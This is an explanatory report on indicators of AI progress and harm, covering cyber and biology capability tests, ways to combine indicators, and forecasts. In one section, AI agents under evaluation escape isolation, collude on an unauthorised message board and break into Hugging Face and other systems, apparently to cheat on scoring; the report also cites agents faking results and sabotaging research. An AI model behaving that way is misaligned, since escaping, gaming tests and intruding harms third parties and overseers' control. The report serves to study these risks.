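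Generation can become more expensive too. PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and Washington, DC, and pays power stations in advance to be available. In June 2025, its independent monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimated that existing and expected data centres had added $9.3 billion to the cost of one year of these payments. Households pay part of that, but their bills don't show how much. A resident whose bill rises by $15 can't work out how much of the increase comes from the data centre down the road, since fuel prices and storm repairs also raise bills.

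### Outside rich countries

Most of the evidence so far comes from the US. Reuel and colleagues also found that outside evaluators concentrate on American models, followed by Chinese ones, and give far less attention to models for languages and regions with fewer resources. A low incident count for a country could mean that AI has done little harm there, or that few journalists there write about AI in a language the databases cover well.

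*Next-Billion AI Index* (Rawat, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure for places where many people are using digital technology for the first time. The index rates an AI system as weak, moderate or strong on ten properties, including cost, reliability under poor infrastructure, ease of use, trustworthiness and fit with local cultures. A model could have the highest ECI score and still rate as weak because it needs a fast connection and a subscription paid in dollars.

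The researchers tried out the index with eleven founders, developers and product leaders, mainly in India, with three in Kenya and one in Ghana. Ten named cost among their most important considerations, five named ease of use and four named trustworthiness. Several wanted an explanation with each rating, since a low price today may not last. The paper publishes no ratings, because the exercise tested the index rather than the systems. An early draft included sustainability, but the researchers dropped it because they considered it a matter of infrastructure rather than adoption. The index therefore covers few of the concerns of someone who lives beside a data centre.

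None of the eleven took part as an affected user, which Rawat and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. For ordinary people's views, they rely on a 2025 survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG in 47 countries, which found that about 57% of people in emerging economies trusted AI, compared with 39% in rich ones. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) reports from the same survey that 74% of people in Nigeria and 69% in China believed that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% in the US.

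These answers could reflect real differences in experience. A chatbot's medical advice is more useful to someone who lives a day's journey from a doctor, and fewer people in Nigeria than in the US have office jobs that AI threatens. The answers could also reflect how little people have heard about the harms. To tell which, a survey would have to ask how AI had helped or harmed respondents in the past year. Rawat and colleagues want local people to help write the questions for future versions of their index, which would also be a good way to start such a survey.

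## Do tests of dangerous capability predict harm?

Incident databases, lawsuits and payroll records show harm only after it has happened. To get an earlier warning, developers and governments test whether models have dangerous skills, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon.

These tests measure *hazard*, meaning what a model could do that would hurt people, rather than the *harm* that actually occurs. A frayed climbing rope is a hazard, but it harms nobody until someone climbs on it. Whether a dangerous model causes harm depends on who has access to it, whether someone misuses it or it malfunctions, who is exposed, and how good their defences are.

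Suppose a model breaks into a certain kind of office network in 30% of attempts. If ten criminals use it and each attacks 100 such networks, there will be about 300 break-ins. If the developer blocks nine of them from using the model, there will be about 30. If a security update then cuts the success rate to 3%, there will be about three break-ins. The model and its original test score are the same in all three cases.

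### From scores to thresholds

Developers use test results to decide which safeguards a model needs. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model is High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open up new ones. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

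As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in its February 2026 system card. According to Reuters, OpenAI said on 7 August that it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical level on 1 September. The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests.

Test scores don't translate directly into capability levels, because the levels describe what a model can do in the real world. Developers have to judge whether the evidence rules out a dangerous ability. If they can't rule it out, that can justify safeguards long before anyone proves the model has it.

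A model below a threshold may still be dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but hadn't crossed CB-2, the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Each developer also defines its own thresholds, so OpenAI's "Critical" level has no exact equivalent at Anthropic.

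### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models' cyber skills on simulated networks called ranges. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network. A complete attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, which it did in three of ten attempts in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

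A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. It was probably better than the earlier version, because it also completed a second range that the earlier one had never finished. The improvement on the first range alone could easily be luck, because with so few attempts, two equally good versions would show a gap at least this large in the newer one's favour nearly one time in five.

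Both ranges were easier than many real targets because they had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore built Zero Energy, a better-protected network with no planted attack route. On 1 December 2026, it announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

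*OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that AISI calls this result "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of the models' skill, since more money or better supporting software might improve their results. But the models could do worse against real organisations, because AISI had disabled their safeguards and some of the network's protections, no security team was watching, and a configuration mistake gave them a better starting position than intended.

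In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any well-protected organisation. But he notes that the test's simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

An attacker doesn't need to succeed reliably if attempts are cheap. A hundred attempts at $168 each would cost $16,800, and if real defences stopped 95% of them, the attacker would still get into five networks. This assumes the attacker has a model as skilled as GPT-6.2 Astra but without its safeguards, so the risk depends heavily on who can get access to one.

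### The attacks of autumn 2026

Several governments reported AI-assisted attacks that autumn. The European Commission detected one on 22 October, and some of its digital tools were still offline four weeks later, according to Associated Press' *A cyberattack using artificial intelligence targeted the EU in October, official says* (2026). WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) reports a breach of Canada's export permit system and an attack that took some services of Britain's welfare and pensions department offline. Canada did not link its case to the others.

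Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) says the attackers in the European case reportedly used ARTEX, an openly available tool that runs attacks largely on its own. The Canadian government said that many of the weaknesses attackers exploit are well known, but that AI helps attackers find and use them faster. A test of whether the best model can invent new attacks would miss much of this danger.

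The best models' scores may still have given some warning. In one comparison, AISI found that an open-weight model trailed the best models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If that lag also applies to The Last Ones, which a model first completed in April, open-weight models of similar skill would have appeared between August and November. The European attack falls within that period. But Help Net Security doesn't report which model ARTEX was running, and the attackers may not have needed one that good, so the timing could be a coincidence.

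### Novices in a laboratory

In biology, the best evidence on whether test scores carry over to practice comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience up to eight weeks in a laboratory. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the rest could also use leading AI models without safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests). Participants worked alone on tasks that modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.

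AISI had found that leading models far surpassed people with PhDs on biology questions, which suggested that AI would help participants a lot. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of participants with AI would complete the core sequence, compared with 12% of those without it. Four of 77 participants with AI (5.2%) and five of 76 without it (6.6%) completed it.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices struggled to recognise wrong answers or ask good follow-up questions. The models often recommended incorrect materials for one task, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Benchmark questions come from experts who know which details matter, and answering them requires no manual skill.

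So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it doesn't show that AI was useless. Someone who had thought no effect and a doubling equally likely beforehand should have been only about 60% confident in no effect after seeing no significant difference. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of 22 steps.

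In a December 2025 press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that was previously out of reach. This seems to contradict the trial, though both could be true if the tasks or the amount of support differed. Five people in Hong and colleagues' trial completed the core sequence without AI, so success by non-experts is evidence of AI's help only if a similar group without AI does worse.

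The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and the best ECI score has risen about 17 points since GPT-5's release in August 2025. The trial's participants were also novices, so it can't test Anthropic's claim about Mythos 5, which concerns well-resourced attackers. AI might help people with training more than it helped the novices, because they can spot a wrong answer and use the rest.

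### When the evaluation caused the harm

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of several models with reduced safeguards. Agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet, but they got around those restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. They also compromised OpenAI's own research systems and an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

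Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI publicly took responsibility five days later. Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated independently. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be looking for information about how the evaluation was scored, mainly to cheat on tasks they couldn't solve. The investigators had six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI to read the records, and had to let OpenAI remove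 confidential details. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

Cyber tests like AISI's measure what a model can do when told to attack. They can't show how often a model will do something it wasn't asked to do. Nobody told these agents to attack Hugging Face, and some recognised that it was outside their task. A score for a single agent also misses what hundreds can do together, and METR found that these agents reached milestones none could have reached alone. The model that drove the attack was for internal use only, so a safety check just before public release would have happened after the attack, if at all.

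Faulty tasks, which usually just distort scores, contributed to the attack. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and some were impossible by mistake. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their unauthorised message board.

Unauthorised messages and internet access gave a better warning of the break-in than any score. An internal team at OpenAI noticed them in late May, about six weeks beforehand, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant they were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

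On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed similar incidents in which its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder, though that count doesn't measure how common such behaviour is.

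### What experts fear and what anyone measures

Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts between September and November 2025, before these incidents. For each risk they knew about, experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe within five years if nobody took additional precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, over a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity and gives examples of what tests and records cover.

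| Risk | Chance of catastrophe | What tests can measure | What records can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | Cyber and biology skills | Agent incidents, such as METR's 44 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | Cyber and biology skills | Attacks that victims disclose |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | Almost nothing | Revenue and ownership of chips |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | Almost nothing | Release dates, skipped precautions if someone reveals them |
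| False information | 12.8% | Factual errors | Cases that reach the press |

Capability tests concentrate on the first two rows, which have the highest chances of catastrophe. That is a sensible priority, but the experts rated all five risks almost equally severe, with averages between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. No test of a model can show whether a few companies are gaining too much power or whether competition is making them careless, because these risks depend on companies and markets.

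The percentages are opinions and are probably on the high side. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The ranking of risks is probably more useful than the exact figures.

Experts rated users and the general public the most vulnerable to most risks, and AI infrastructure providers the least. They made an exception for cyberattacks when they rated these providers as fairly safe, and the July attack hit companies of this kind. The experts gave most responsibility for prevention to general-purpose model developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

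The survey's definition of vulnerability may also miss some victims. It combines how badly an actor would be harmed with how much the actor interacts with or depends on AI. A government office that uses no AI could score low on the second part, yet an attacker with an AI tool could still break into its systems.

### When a test gives useful warning

A test best predicts harm when its task closely resembles the harmful act. Simulated networks can run much of the same software as real ones, so a model that breaks into a simulated network has already done much of what a real attack requires. A model that correctly answers a biology question has done much less of what a successful experiment requires.

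Scoring partial progress also helps. The Last Ones counts completed steps, so defenders could see models getting closer to a full attack before any of them completed one. Zero Energy provided no such warning, because OpenAI's models solved it the first time AISI used it. A low score is reassuring only if testers tried hard to get the best performance out of the model, and the two versions of Mythos Preview suggest that even then the reassurance may not last long.

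How much certainty a test must provide depends on the decision it informs. Haigh advises organisations to fix weaknesses within hours, take unnecessary services off the internet and keep tested backups. These steps are worth taking even if AI attacks turn out to be rarer than the tests suggest, because they also protect against ordinary criminals. To predict how many clients will suffer a break-in next year, an insurer needs to know much more than a test score, including how many attackers have capable models and how quickly its clients install updates.

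## Which methods could combine the indicators?

Analysts can combine indicators by converting them to a common unit, averaging them into an index, showing them side by side, or measuring how well one predicts another. An insurer using the first method would probably convert a cyber test score, the number of attackers and the speed of its clients' updates into dollars.

### Putting a price on everything

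Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use expected harm to compare developers' thresholds for cyber risk. OpenAI's High level depends on what a model can do, while the threshold of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, depends on how much harm the model would add. The two describe roughly the same danger, yet a model could cross one and not the other. For each type of attack, the common measure is

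expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

The harm from AI is this figure with AI minus the figure without it. Anterola and colleagues multiply the difference by a factor for access. The factor is 1 if anyone can use the model through the developer's servers, lower if access is restricted, and possibly higher if anyone can download the model.

Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 3%, expected harm rises to $45 million, so AI adds $25 million. An access factor of 0.2 would reduce the added harm to $5 million, and a factor of 2 would raise it to $50 million. Of these numbers, a test of the model could inform only the 3% success rate.

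The other numbers are hard to find. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion for the world's yearly cybercrime damage without AI, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were about a thirtieth of the $500 billion estimate. They calculate no total for biological attacks, because there are no modern cases from which to estimate any of the three terms. They would also measure the harm from these attacks in casualties instead of dollars, since a dollar figure requires a contestable price for a human life.

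Working time is a more natural unit for AI's benefits. In Lazer and colleagues' survey, AI saved American workers at least 0.96 hours a week on average. At $40 an hour and 48 working weeks, that is worth $1,843 a year. Barrero and colleagues found that US firms expected to spend an average of $2,068 per employee on AI in 2026. AI therefore seems to cost more than it saves at $40 an hour, but at $50 the saving is worth $2,304 and AI seems to pay for itself. The wage is an assumption, the 0.96 is a minimum based on workers' own estimates, and the two surveys cover different people. The conversion shows which numbers people would have to agree on before they could settle whether AI pays for itself.

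The hours on METR's charts can't be used in this calculation, because a model fails half of the tasks at its time horizon and someone has to check which ones it failed.

### Is money the least bad summary?

Some critics of capability scales argued in 2026 that economic measures are the least bad summary of AI progress. What customers pay for a better model shows what the improvement is worth to them, though not how much more capable the model is. Economic figures also need less interpretation. Most people understand why a doubling of unemployment would matter, but few know whether they should care if the ECI reaches 300. And if AI transforms the world, it will probably change the economy drastically in the process.

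The most serious objection is that prices leave out harms nobody pays for. When a teenager's classmates use an app to make a fake nude image of her, the only effect on revenue is the price of the app. Prices also leave out benefits people get for free, such as a chatbot's explanation of an eviction notice.

Revenue can also reflect subsidies. If a developer charges $20 a month for a subscription that costs $30 to provide, its investors pay a third of the cost, and sales depend partly on how long they are willing to keep paying. If a chip maker invests in a developer that uses the money to buy the chip maker's products, the chip maker's revenue rises without any new demand from users.

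Falling prices cause the opposite error. In the earlier example of two models, the token cost of a completed task fell from $4.00 to $3.33. If the buyer had ordered the same number of tasks, the developer's revenue would have fallen by 17%, although the buyer was better off.

Finally, revenue lags behind capability, because a new ability earns nothing until someone builds a product around it and customers change how they work. Some abilities, such as the cyber skills that led OpenAI to rate GPT-6 Astra Critical, are not on general sale.

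Money is a good summary of AI's commercial importance but a poor early warning. Indicators can be truly converted into money where there is a market price or an agreed rate, such as a wage. Where there is neither, whoever does the conversion has to make a value judgement, which is easy to miss when the result is in dollars.

### Averaging indicators into an index

A composite index rescales several indicators, gives each a weight and adds them up. It needs no other data, but its result depends heavily on choices that have nothing to do with AI.

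One of these choices is where to put zero, which affects any gain expressed as a percentage. The best ECI score rises by 14 points a year, which is 9% of GPT-5's score of 150. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every model's score, GPT-5 would score 50, and the same 14-point rise would be 28%.

This matters as soon as someone averages growth rates. Over roughly the past year, capital spending by the four largest technology companies rose by 84%, and the share of US firms using AI rose by 45%, from 17.3% to 25.0%. The table combines these two figures with the rise in the ECI:

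| Weights | Index growth with GPT-5 at 150 | With GPT-5 at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 46% | 52% |
| 60% spending, 20% each for the others | 61% | 65% |
| 60% capability, 20% each for the others | 31% | 43% |

"AI progress" over the past year was therefore between 31% and 65%, depending on two choices that no measurement can settle. Measuring each indicator in standard deviations from its own average would remove the problem with the zero, but someone would still have to choose the weights.

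Weights can also reverse a ranking. Suppose country A scores 90 out of 100 for the capability of its models, 40 for their use and 30 for protecting people from harm, while country B scores 60 on all three. With equal weights, B leads by 60 to 53. If capability counts for 60% and the others for 20% each, A leads by 68 to 60. A overtakes B when capability's weight passes about 45%, if the other two share the rest equally. A government could therefore choose weights that put its own country first.

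People disagree about whether a rise in some indicators counts as progress. For example, the employment gap for young workers in occupations exposed to AI grew from 15% to 19% in a year. An investor might count that as evidence that AI is becoming more useful, while a graduate would count it as a loss. An index that includes the gap has to either add or subtract it, and either choice builds one group's view into the total.

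The ECI avoids some of these problems because it combines only benchmarks, which mostly rank models in a similar order, and because people can check its predictions against new scores. Spending, adoption and harm have no such common factor. An index of all three could be useful for a narrow purpose, such as deciding which regions need retraining money first, if the people affected had a say in the weights. As a general measure of AI progress, it would appear to convert the three into a common unit without actually doing so.

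### Keeping indicators apart

A dashboard shows the indicators separately, so it doesn't need weights. Stanford's AI Index does this with chapters on topics such as technical performance, the economy and public opinion. The International AI Safety Report 2026 discusses capabilities, risks and safeguards in turn. The data can come from many sources, but each indicator needs a stable definition and a note on what it leaves out.

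Two proposals from 2026 apply this approach to the automation of AI research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics, based on experiments, staff surveys, day-to-day operations, and company structure. Besides the extent of automation, the metrics cover the pace of progress and whether people can still oversee the work. No single metric is reliable, but one can sometimes make up for another's weakness, as in these examples:

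| What a company might observe | Possible meaning | Another explanation | What would help to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing takes a larger share of research spending | AI is replacing staff | Chips cost more | Number of researchers |
| Fewer researchers | AI does more of the work | The company changed its strategy | How the remaining researchers spend their time |
| Staff report large speed-ups | AI makes them faster | They misjudge their own speed | Trials with and without AI |
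| Fewer defects found in AI's work | AI makes fewer mistakes | People check less carefully | Amount and type of human review |
| More attempts by AI to sabotage research | AI is behaving worse | Monitoring has improved | Tests of how many planted attempts the monitoring catches |

The fourth row resembles the software company in He and colleagues' study, where reversals of earlier changes hadn't become more common but human review had declined.

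Even a pair of metrics can mislead. Chan and colleagues point out that human labour may become more valuable shortly before full automation, because people still do the tasks that limit the pace of the rest. A developer could therefore keep hiring researchers until quite late, so a stable headcount would be poor evidence that automation is far off.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop run by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and lists 14 indicators in three groups: broad capabilities, benchmarks of AI research skills, and signs from inside companies. Benchmarks can give early warning but don't reflect real working conditions, while signs from inside companies do reflect them but may come late. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the two most advanced kinds of work, coming up with research ideas and setting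 a research strategy. Outsiders might therefore see little evidence of automation at that level until shortly before it was complete.

They mark only three of the indicators as both especially valuable and easy to collect: the length of tasks AI can complete, the pace of progress in AI research, and researchers' own impressions. Most information from inside companies is patchy and voluntary, and companies may have investors in mind when they choose what to share.

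Better data might not end the argument either. Toner and colleagues give the example of a model that struggles with a mouse and keyboard. People who expect slow progress may conclude that it lacks general intelligence, while those who expect fast progress may blame a software problem that someone will soon fix. A dashboard can show that two indicators are compatible, but readers can still explain away whichever one they dislike unless they say in advance what would change their minds.

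### An agreed rule for a break in the trend

One way to limit that freedom is to attach a rule to an indicator, but developers' thresholds for automated research are hard to compare. OpenAI's refers to a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's refers to a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to automation, and Google DeepMind's to progress "substantially accelerating". Anterola and colleagues propose progress at five times the earlier trend for at least three months as a minimum that all three developers could accept.

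They treat OpenAI's and Anthropic's versions as potentially equivalent, and the two do give the same amount of extra progress if the doubling lasts a year. Five times the normal pace for three months produces 15 months' worth of progress, 12 more than usual. Twice the normal pace for a year produces 24 months' worth, also 12 more than usual.

Anterola and colleagues apply the rule by comparing a developer's newest leading model with one released at least three months earlier, using the ECI or a similar index. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, 134 days later. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, 2.66 times the baseline rate of 16.4 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross the threshold. Anterola and colleagues read the scores off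 a chart, but an error of a point or two wouldn't change the result.

The rule compares only differences between scores, so it doesn't matter where the index puts its zero, but each point must represent the same amount of progress. If five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, as on Epoch AI's index, converting the scores to hours would make Mythos Preview's rate of progress about 65 times the baseline, far above the threshold. Anterola and colleagues deal with this by taking the logarithm of any measure that grows exponentially. That is a sensible convention, but a regulator who adopted the rule would have to include it in the rule's text.

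A bigger weakness is that the rule can miss slower but longer accelerations. A developer that kept up twice its normal pace for two years would gain two extra years of progress without triggering the rule, while one that kept up five times its normal pace for three months would gain one extra year and trigger it. The slower case is plausible, since METR's November estimate for Anthropic was 1.9 times the earlier pace, which is close to the company's own threshold but far below five. Anterola and colleagues present their rule as a floor and would let developers set stricter ones, so a second trigger for long accelerations would fit their approach.

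The rule also lags behind current progress, because a model's score reflects work done before that model could help with research. A company could delay a release to stay under the threshold, unless auditors saw its unreleased models. A jump in the index could also come from extra computing power instead of automation, though Anterola and colleagues argue that faster progress is a concern whatever its cause.

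### Calibrating tests against real use

Calibration means testing a set of AI systems, measuring how the same systems perform in use, and estimating how well one result predicts the other. Suppose five models score 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on a test of invoice processing. A firm tries all five and can use 20%, 24%, 31%, 33% and 42% of their work without corrections. The test scores are much higher than the shares of usable work, but they still predict them well. Each extra ten points on the test corresponds to about 5.3 more percentage points of usable work, so the firm should be able to use about 43% of the work from a model that scores 95%.

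That prediction could be wrong. Another firm's invoices may be messier, so the estimate needs data from many workplaces. A score of 95% is also outside the range of the original data. Predictions will often go beyond the data like this, because people mostly want them for models better than any they have tried. Workplace results take so long to appear that they usually describe older models.

The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME) is building a system that could combine some of the indicators. Under the plan described in *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026), large panels of people would carry out realistic tasks with commercial AI systems and report what happened, including when they corrected the AI, worked around it or gave up. Scripted chatbot sessions would run through the same scenarios without human participants. If the AI completed 90% of a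 scenario's tasks in scripted sessions but people completed only 60% with its help, most of the failures would come from how people and the AI worked together.

Evaluators would score both sets of results with human-designed rubrics and again with an AI judge. Comparing the scores could reveal errors like those of the automated judge on the Remote Labor Index, which was too lenient.

FRAME plans six groups of metrics, from how much people use a system to its effects on organisations and culture. The white paper leaves the formulas for later and reports no trial results, so readers can't yet judge from it how well FRAME's tests predict anything. The project is based at Virginia State University and managed with the company Civitaas Insights. Organisations can pay for trials of their own uses of AI, but Schwartz and Waters say that sponsors don't control the methods or what FRAME publishes.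 Membership depends on active contribution, according to Virginia State University's *FRAME*.

Some projects already combine laboratory and field tests. In *ARIA Participation and CoRIx*, the US standards institute NIST describes its programme of model testing, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and field testing. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026), a companion project to FRAME, adds studies that follow a system's use over time.

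FRAME's panels can only partly replace field data. To protect privacy, the project recreates workplaces instead of using organisations' internal records. A nurse on a panel can show where a chatbot's advice is confusing, but she has no patients waiting while she checks it. The panels could therefore predict friction and errors fairly well but provide little evidence about a hospital's costs or its patients' health.

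Full calibration needs records that outsiders rarely see:

| Who holds the data | What they hold | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Scores and dates of unreleased models, how computing power is divided between tasks, defects in AI-written work | Whether AI is speeding up AI research |
| Cloud companies | How busy their chips are, and how much customers use for training and for running models | Whether new data centres lead to better models or more use |
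| Employers | Which staff used which model for which task, their output and corrections, hiring and pay | Whether higher test scores lead to better work or fewer jobs |

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of the developers' figures confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would be enough for a dashboard but not for calibration, the only one of these methods that measures how well one indicator predicts another. Calibration needs matched records of the same model doing the same kind of task in a test and at work. Even the company records that He and colleagues used don't show which model anyone was working with.

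## How does the choice of indicator change a forecast?

Such matched records barely exist, so most published forecasts extend the trend in one indicator to find the date when it reaches some important level. That date depends on which indicator and level the forecaster chooses, and which years the trend comes from.

### From hours to a date

METR's time horizon is a popular choice because it has a long trend and an intuitive unit. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, or 13.9 times as long, so the horizon has to double 3.8 times to get there. How soon that happens depends on the doubling time:

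| Doubling time | Basis | Horizon reaches a working month |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024 | January 2027 |
| Four months | Several estimates from spring 2026 | May 2027 |
| Seven months | METR's original trend since 2019 | April 2028 |

The starting point also affects the forecast. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. With four-month doublings, a trend starting at 5 hours reaches a working month in October 2027, while one starting at 66 hours would have reached it in July 2026. METR's newer result for GPT-6 Astra, about a work week (40 hours) in September 2026, makes the upper end look much too high. It also supports the middle row, since rising from 12 hours to 40 in seven months is a doubling every four months.

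The May 2027 forecast is for a model that completes half of the month-long tasks in a test suite, and most employers would want a higher success rate. If a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, as in the earlier worked example, reaching 80% on month-long tasks takes another 2.3 doublings, which moves the date to February 2028. That assumes the gap between the two horizons stays the same, but on OpenAI's own research tasks it grew between March and October 2026.

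Work is also messier than METR's tasks. A mistake may be impossible to undo, or nobody may be able to tell for weeks whether the job went well. When METR introduced the measure, it found that models did worse on its messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messy and neat ones. If that still holds, messiness delays the date when models can do a job but doesn't change how fast they improve. A suite of mostly software tasks can't show how long that delay would be for running a marketing campaign. Once a model can do the job, firms still have to buy it, reorganise work around it and check what it produces.

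### Three routes to one milestone

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises it, coding agents start to speed up AI research substantially in 2027, AI passes human level around mid-year, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the three indicators that the group's forecasts now use. All three are meant to estimate when the *Automated Coder* will arrive, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

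Time horizon is the easiest of the three to measure, but nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have. Requiring a three-year horizon instead of a one-year horizon adds 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the current pace. Forecasters also disagree about whether the horizon will grow faster than exponentially, which can change the forecast date by much more.

The second indicator, and the one the group trusts most, is coding uplift: how many times faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so the simple version of the model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

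months to go = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at which an Automated Coder exists, and d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's medians in August 2026 were 2, 20 and 5. That gives 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table keeps his other two numbers and changes only today's uplift:

| Uplift today | Where the figure comes from | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
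| 1.04 | Low end of METR's second trial with developers | April 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | September 2027 |

The dates differ by two and a half years because people disagree about how much AI helps programmers today. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, since METR thinks its trial understated the benefit.

Surveys could narrow this range only if people agreed on what to ask. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the median participant estimated that AI made them 3 times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. Using 3 instead of 1.4 in the formula shifts the forecast by almost a year. METR expects speed to overstate value, presumably because people spend some of the saved time on work that wasn't worth doing before. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already concluded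 that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing.

The estimated growth rate has problems too. Anthropic's surveys put uplift at 1.25 with one model and 4 with another seven months later, but the first figure is a median among heavy users of its coding tool and the second is a geometric mean. Taken at face value, the figures imply a doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project corrects for an unusually strong model and gets 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

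The third indicator is the leading developer's revenue, which has so far risen tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. Revenue figures come from financial accounts rather than impressions, but the level that corresponds to an Automated Coder is again a guess. The group expects revenue to grow five- to sevenfold a year, so a guess that is wrong by a factor of three would move the date by seven or eight months. Revenue can also rise because a company shifts chips from research to serving customers, which would make an Automated Coder less likely to arrive soon.

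All three indicators gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for somewhat more confidence. This seems a weak reason, because the same people chose the parameters for all three calculations, which also rely on the same projection of effective compute. The group acknowledges that it may have unconsciously picked numbers that confirmed its existing views.

### Behind schedule in August, ahead in November

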